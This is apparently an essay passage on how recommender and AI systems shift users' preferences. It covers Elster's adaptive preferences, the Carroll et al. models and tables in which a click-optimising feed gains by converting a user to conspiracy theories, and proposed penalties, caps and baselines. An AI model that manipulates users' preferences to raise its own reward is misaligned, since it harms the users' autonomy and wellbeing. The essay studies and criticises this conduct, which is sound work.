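A block that takes 24 hours to lift can help the football fan while he still wants to stop betting. Suppose he never sets one, and by the next season he no longer wants to stop. The block would still work if he used it, but he now says that betting makes matches more exciting and that his old worries were silly.

The feed's operator could then defend what it did with a short argument:

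1. The user approves of his present state.
2. If a user approves of the state an influence has produced, the influence was acceptable.
3. So the influence was acceptable, and there is nothing to reverse.

The first premise may well be true. People do change their minds about betting, and it would be condescending to assume that this man doesn't know his own mind. The second premise is much weaker, because the influence may have produced his approval as well as his betting.

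### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls wants that people have adjusted to what they can get "adaptive preferences".

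The reader whose feed dropped the town council may be in the fox's position. If she now finds local politics dull because she can no longer follow it, her lack of interest is a poor defence of the feed. The football fan's case is different, because his feed added something rather than removing it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The fan felt no such pain, so he doesn't have an adaptive preference in the strict sense. Elster's objection still applies to him, though, because his approval also came from the process it is supposed to justify.

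Adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances can be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences differ from character planning because they depend on covert influence, meaning that the true explanation of the want has to stay hidden from the person or it would stop being the explanation. The fox in the fable can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because they are out of reach, whereas the runner can know why she took up swimming and still want to swim.

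Colburn also discusses a cinema that flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Customers who learn about this may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. This suggests a practical way to test feeds by telling people where a want came from and seeing whether they still have it. The jazz lover might learn that her service began playing jazz because it kept people listening longer. She would probably not mind, and could point to her favourite musicians as reasons to keep listening. The football fan might be less comfortable learning why his feed replaced match reports with betting tips.

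Passing this test isn't enough to make an influence acceptable. Free bets work on many people who know what they are for. Colburn says only that a person's values must be free of covert influence to count as their own, and leaves open whether that is enough.

Even if people approve of their own wants on reflection, that doesn't settle the matter. Colburn uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to believe that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she were free of such disobedient wants. Her upbringing produced that wish, so there is no obvious reason to give it more weight than her reluctance to wash the dishes.

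### Education produces approval too

Users' approval of an influence can still count in its favour even if the influence produced that approval, because disregarding all such approval would also condemn ordinary education. A six-year-old who hates reading practice may be very glad of it at twenty, in large part because of the practice itself. Few people would say that her teachers wronged her, or that her gratitude is worthless as evidence.

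There are good reasons to treat her differently from the football fan. Reading opened up other options, including books that criticise her school, while betting used up his savings. Her teachers presumably meant to benefit her, and she would still be grateful if she knew exactly how they had taught her. But she and the fan both approve, so the second premise fails as a general rule, and telling good influence from bad requires something other than approval.

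Reversibility matters even when the influence is acceptable. The jazz lover doesn't object to how the feed influenced her, but she may get tired of jazz next year and want a feed that can adapt to her new tastes.

### Judging by first, current or final preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In reinforcement learning, a fixed rule usually determines how much reward each action earns. They instead treat the user's preferences as part of the state, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then earn different rewards depending on which preferences are used to evaluate it.

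The main example is a man called Bob. In each round, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. At first, Bob rates a round of conspiracy theories at −100 and a round without them at 10. Seeing the theories turns him into a believer, who rates a round of them at 100 and a round without them at −100. If the system then does nothing for a round, he goes back to his original preferences.

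The totals for two simple policies are:

| Preferences used to judge | Nothing, two rounds | Theories, two rounds | Nothing, three rounds | Theories, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's first preferences | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| His current preferences in each round | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

The system should never show Bob the theories if we judge by his first preferences, and should always show them if we judge by his final ones. If we judge by his current preferences, it should leave him alone if there are two rounds but convert him if there are three, because the later rounds then make up for the bad first one. Mixing the two actions doesn't beat the better policy in any row.

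The argument from approval uses the last row. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks in effect use the middle row, so they can gain from changing their users.

Whether it is safe to optimise for a user's first preferences depends on when the record starts. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories at that point, the best policy by this standard is to keep showing them to him, and to convert him again if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A company that decided today to protect its users' existing preferences would also lock in any changes it had already made to them.

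Satisfying a person's first preferences can also require a change that the person will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would accept the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed. But no rule based only on these preferences and how they change can permit one and forbid the other, because the two cases are identical in those respects.

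### At least as good as doing nothing

One response is to allow only influence that every version of the user would accept. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

value of π, judged by θ ≥ value of doing nothing, judged by θ

for every set of preferences θ that the system could bring about. If several policies pass, the system should pick one that can't be improved by the standards of one θ without becoming worse by those of another.

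The conspiracy feed fails the criterion because Bob, with his original preferences, rates every round of it below doing nothing. Diana's trainer fails for the same reason, so it has to leave her inactive. In four of the paper's five worked examples, the criterion selects whatever the researchers treat as doing nothing.

This happens because a policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every θ, so doing nothing always passes. Every θ includes preferences the user may never have. If a music service could make a listener hate jazz, the criterion could rule out every jazz track because of that possible future preference, even though she loves jazz now. Giving a system more ways to change people therefore can't loosen the criterion, and will often tighten it.

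Carroll and colleagues accept that this criterion is very cautious, and suggest that if no action passes it, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count, and each either risks unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be practical. The criterion would still suit a feature that nobody needs, such as betting tips in a feed of match reports, much better than it would suit a language course.

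### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier proposed something less strict. Their method lets a recommender change people's preferences but makes large changes costly to it. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what people saw and chose, so that it estimates each person's preferences and uses them to predict the next choice.
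2. Run the model forward with a recommender that the company hasn't released yet, to see where people's preferences would go.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers are willing to trust.
4. Train the recommender again with a penalty for departing from them.

The paper uses two safe shifts. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen if the user saw random recommendations, which the researchers call the natural shift. The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

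D = Σ (value of the chosen item by the changed preferences − its value by the safe preferences)

Suppose a listener picks a track that scores 8 by the taste her feed has given her, but only 3 by the taste she would have had without the feed. That choice adds 5 to the distance.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users over ten rounds. They built the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which gave a recommender a reason to push people towards those preferences. The penalised recommenders gave equal weight to engagement and to the value of the chosen items by each of the two safe standards:

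| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items that users would have found worthless under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that reduction as slight, though an operator that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

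Those results use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real company would have. When the researchers trained the long-horizon recommenders on their estimated model instead, the penalty still worked. The model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the one without a penalty, whose true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model therefore greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that changed users most, which is the one an operator would most need to detect.

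The distance measure also misses some changes in what people want, because it counts only the items they choose. Suppose a feed full of football leaves someone's love of football unchanged but ends their interest in local politics. They then choose only football, which they value as much as they would have anyway, so the distance is zero and the system gets no penalty.

### Caps and budgets

With a penalty, enough extra engagement can pay for any change in the user. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits instead. They compare the user's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ stands for the user's preferences at time t, and d is some measure of distance, the gap is

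Δ(t) = d(expected θₜ under π, expected θₜ under π₀)

The bounded-influence constraint then requires both

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Here δ is the cap on each step and B is the total budget. Suppose a music service measures a listener's interest in jazz once a month on a scale from 0 to 100, with a cap of 10 and a budget of 60. If the service raises her interest to 5 points above the baseline in the first month and it stays there, this increase is always within the cap. But it uses 5 points of the budget each month, so the budget runs out after a year.

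Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on speed, but the formula limits how far the user can be from the baseline. The listener could move 10 points in her first month without exceeding the cap, but she could never move 11, even over twenty years. A speed limit would restrict how much Δ grows from one step to the next. The budget adds up the gap at every step, so any lasting change, such as a love of jazz acquired at twenty, will eventually exhaust it if the measurements go on for long enough.

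Another weakness comes from comparing expected preferences. Recall the listener with mixed tastes who drifts to either 0.96 (nearly all jazz) or −0.96 (nearly all pop). If the two are equally likely, her expected taste is 0. A baseline that keeps her tastes mixed also gives 0, so the gap is zero even though the feed is certain to narrow her taste. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would show the narrowing.

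Kanwal and Tran add a test of later endorsement. The user's dissatisfaction with how things went, judged by their preferences at the end of the period, must stay below a set limit. The argument from approval relies on the same final preferences, but in this test they can only rule an influence out. Approval can't excuse an influence that broke the cap, so the football fan's contentment would not be enough to make his feed acceptable.

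A further constraint forbids the system from doing anything expected to make users' factual beliefs less accurate where their wants depend on those beliefs. This constraint uses information that the preference scores leave out, so it could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The conspiracy feed presumably leaves Bob with false beliefs, and a workout doesn't do that to Diana.

Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and haven't tested it. They leave open how to measure distance, which baseline to use and what the limits should be.

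### Measuring wants

A company that infers what users want from their behaviour has to assume something about how they choose, and the method in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues depends on such an assumption. If the football fan opens fewer betting posts, he may have lost interest, or he may have installed a betting app and no longer need the posts. His clicks would look the same either way. Meta's survey of Reels viewers showed how unreliable such inferences can be even for a single video.

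Asking people directly helps, but their answers depend on the wording and order of the questions. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat each question as itself a small influence. An operator would also be measuring its own compliance, so if it can choose among several reasonable models of its users, it has a motive to pick the one that shows the smallest shift.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose the football fan's service decides to help him and removes most betting posts. A year later, his interest in betting has fallen from 60 to 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. How much the service has influenced him depends on the comparison. With invented figures:

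| Baseline | Interest in betting | Gap from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| His interest when he joined | 5 | 15 |
| His interest before the change | 60 | 40 |
| His predicted interest after a year of random posts | 45 | 25 |
| His predicted interest after a year with a good counsellor | 15 | 5 |

With a cap of 20, the service is within the limit when change is measured from the first or last baseline, but has exceeded it when measured from either of the other two.

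These baselines differ for much the same reason as the two meanings of return. The baseline that Carroll and colleagues call natural is probably the hardest to defend as a picture of life without influence. Ideally, it would describe a person who could consider all the available content and had full control over how their preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues roughly approximate this with random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's own selection. But people don't normally encounter content at random, and in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, interests drifted under random recommendations too.

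Doing nothing is no easier to define, because an empty page, a chronological list and a random selection would each affect people differently. Carroll and colleagues admit that the idea is hard to apply in practice, and say that designers should be more careful about influence where it is especially hard.

Randomised trials can replace some of the guesswork by showing how one version of a system changes people on average compared with another. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigns people to chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, to varying degrees, or to chatbots that avoid one, and compares their preferences over 20 sessions. Such trials can't show which version should be the baseline, because a chatbot that avoids relationships may also change people.

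A baseline can also be accurate and still be a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention isn't good enough when someone's current path includes serious harm, such as addiction. They also suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. That seems right, but choosing a baseline then involves deciding which influences are good, and a cap was supposed to limit influence without requiring that decision.

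### Changes that people welcome

A cap limits welcome and unwelcome changes of the same size equally. It would have stopped the jazz lover from coming to love jazz as quickly as she did, and it might slow down someone who had asked an app to help them enjoy exercise.

One remedy is to exempt changes that the user requested in advance. This fits Elster's idea of character planning, because the person knows what is happening and why. But the feed itself could cause the request. For example, a user who has seen a month of posts about extreme diets may sincerely ask for help wanting less food. A request is better evidence of the user's own wishes if they made it before the system had much chance to influence them on that subject, or if they repeat it after some time away from the system.

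Another remedy is to set different limits for different subjects. Most people would lose very little from a tight limit on new interests in gambling or extreme dieting, whereas the same limit on music would mainly prevent pleasant surprises. However, someone has to decide which subjects get tight limits, and most people would probably agree about gambling but not about religion or politics.

### Who chooses the limits

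If an operator set its own cap, it would have a strong incentive to set it high. A regulator would not have that incentive, but many people would dislike a government deciding how far their political interests may move in a year. Letting users choose the cap avoids both problems and allows for different needs. Someone who has just moved to a new city may want a feed that changes them a great deal, while someone recovering from an eating disorder may want one that barely changes them.

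*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) provides some evidence that people care about such limits, as 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction, with some objecting to a Western or "white male eurocentric" viewpoint and others to a "woke/liberal" one. They variously suspected designers, companies, governments and religious bodies of being behind the bias, so a single limit chosen by any of these would start with little trust. However, the survey was about AI in general, and people who dislike being influenced may not be willing to manage a setting for it.

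The main case against user control is that the feed may already have changed the person choosing the limit. The football fan would now allow a generous amount of betting, and his choice would have the same weakness as his approval. Enforcing an old limit can also be a mistake, because years later it may no longer suit the person who set it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have reconsidered and decided that the rule was too strict.

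Letting users set δ also raises a practical problem, because few people use controls they have to look for, and hardly anyone could say whether they want a δ of 5 or 12. A service could offer something easier to understand, such as a warning when a subject the user had never followed takes up a fifth of their feed. The warning would be based on what people see rather than what they want, but it needs no model of their preferences, and they can check it themselves.

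The job of setting limits is probably best divided between regulators and users. A regulator could set outer limits for children and for a few subjects where the harm is clear, and users could choose stricter ones. The service could also ask new users which changes they would and wouldn't welcome, keep the answers, and show them again if an unwelcome change seemed to be happening. The football fan might then read that he had once said he never wanted to start gambling. He could still decide he had been wrong, but he would be comparing his old and new opinions himself, and the feed would no longer be his only source of information about how he had changed.
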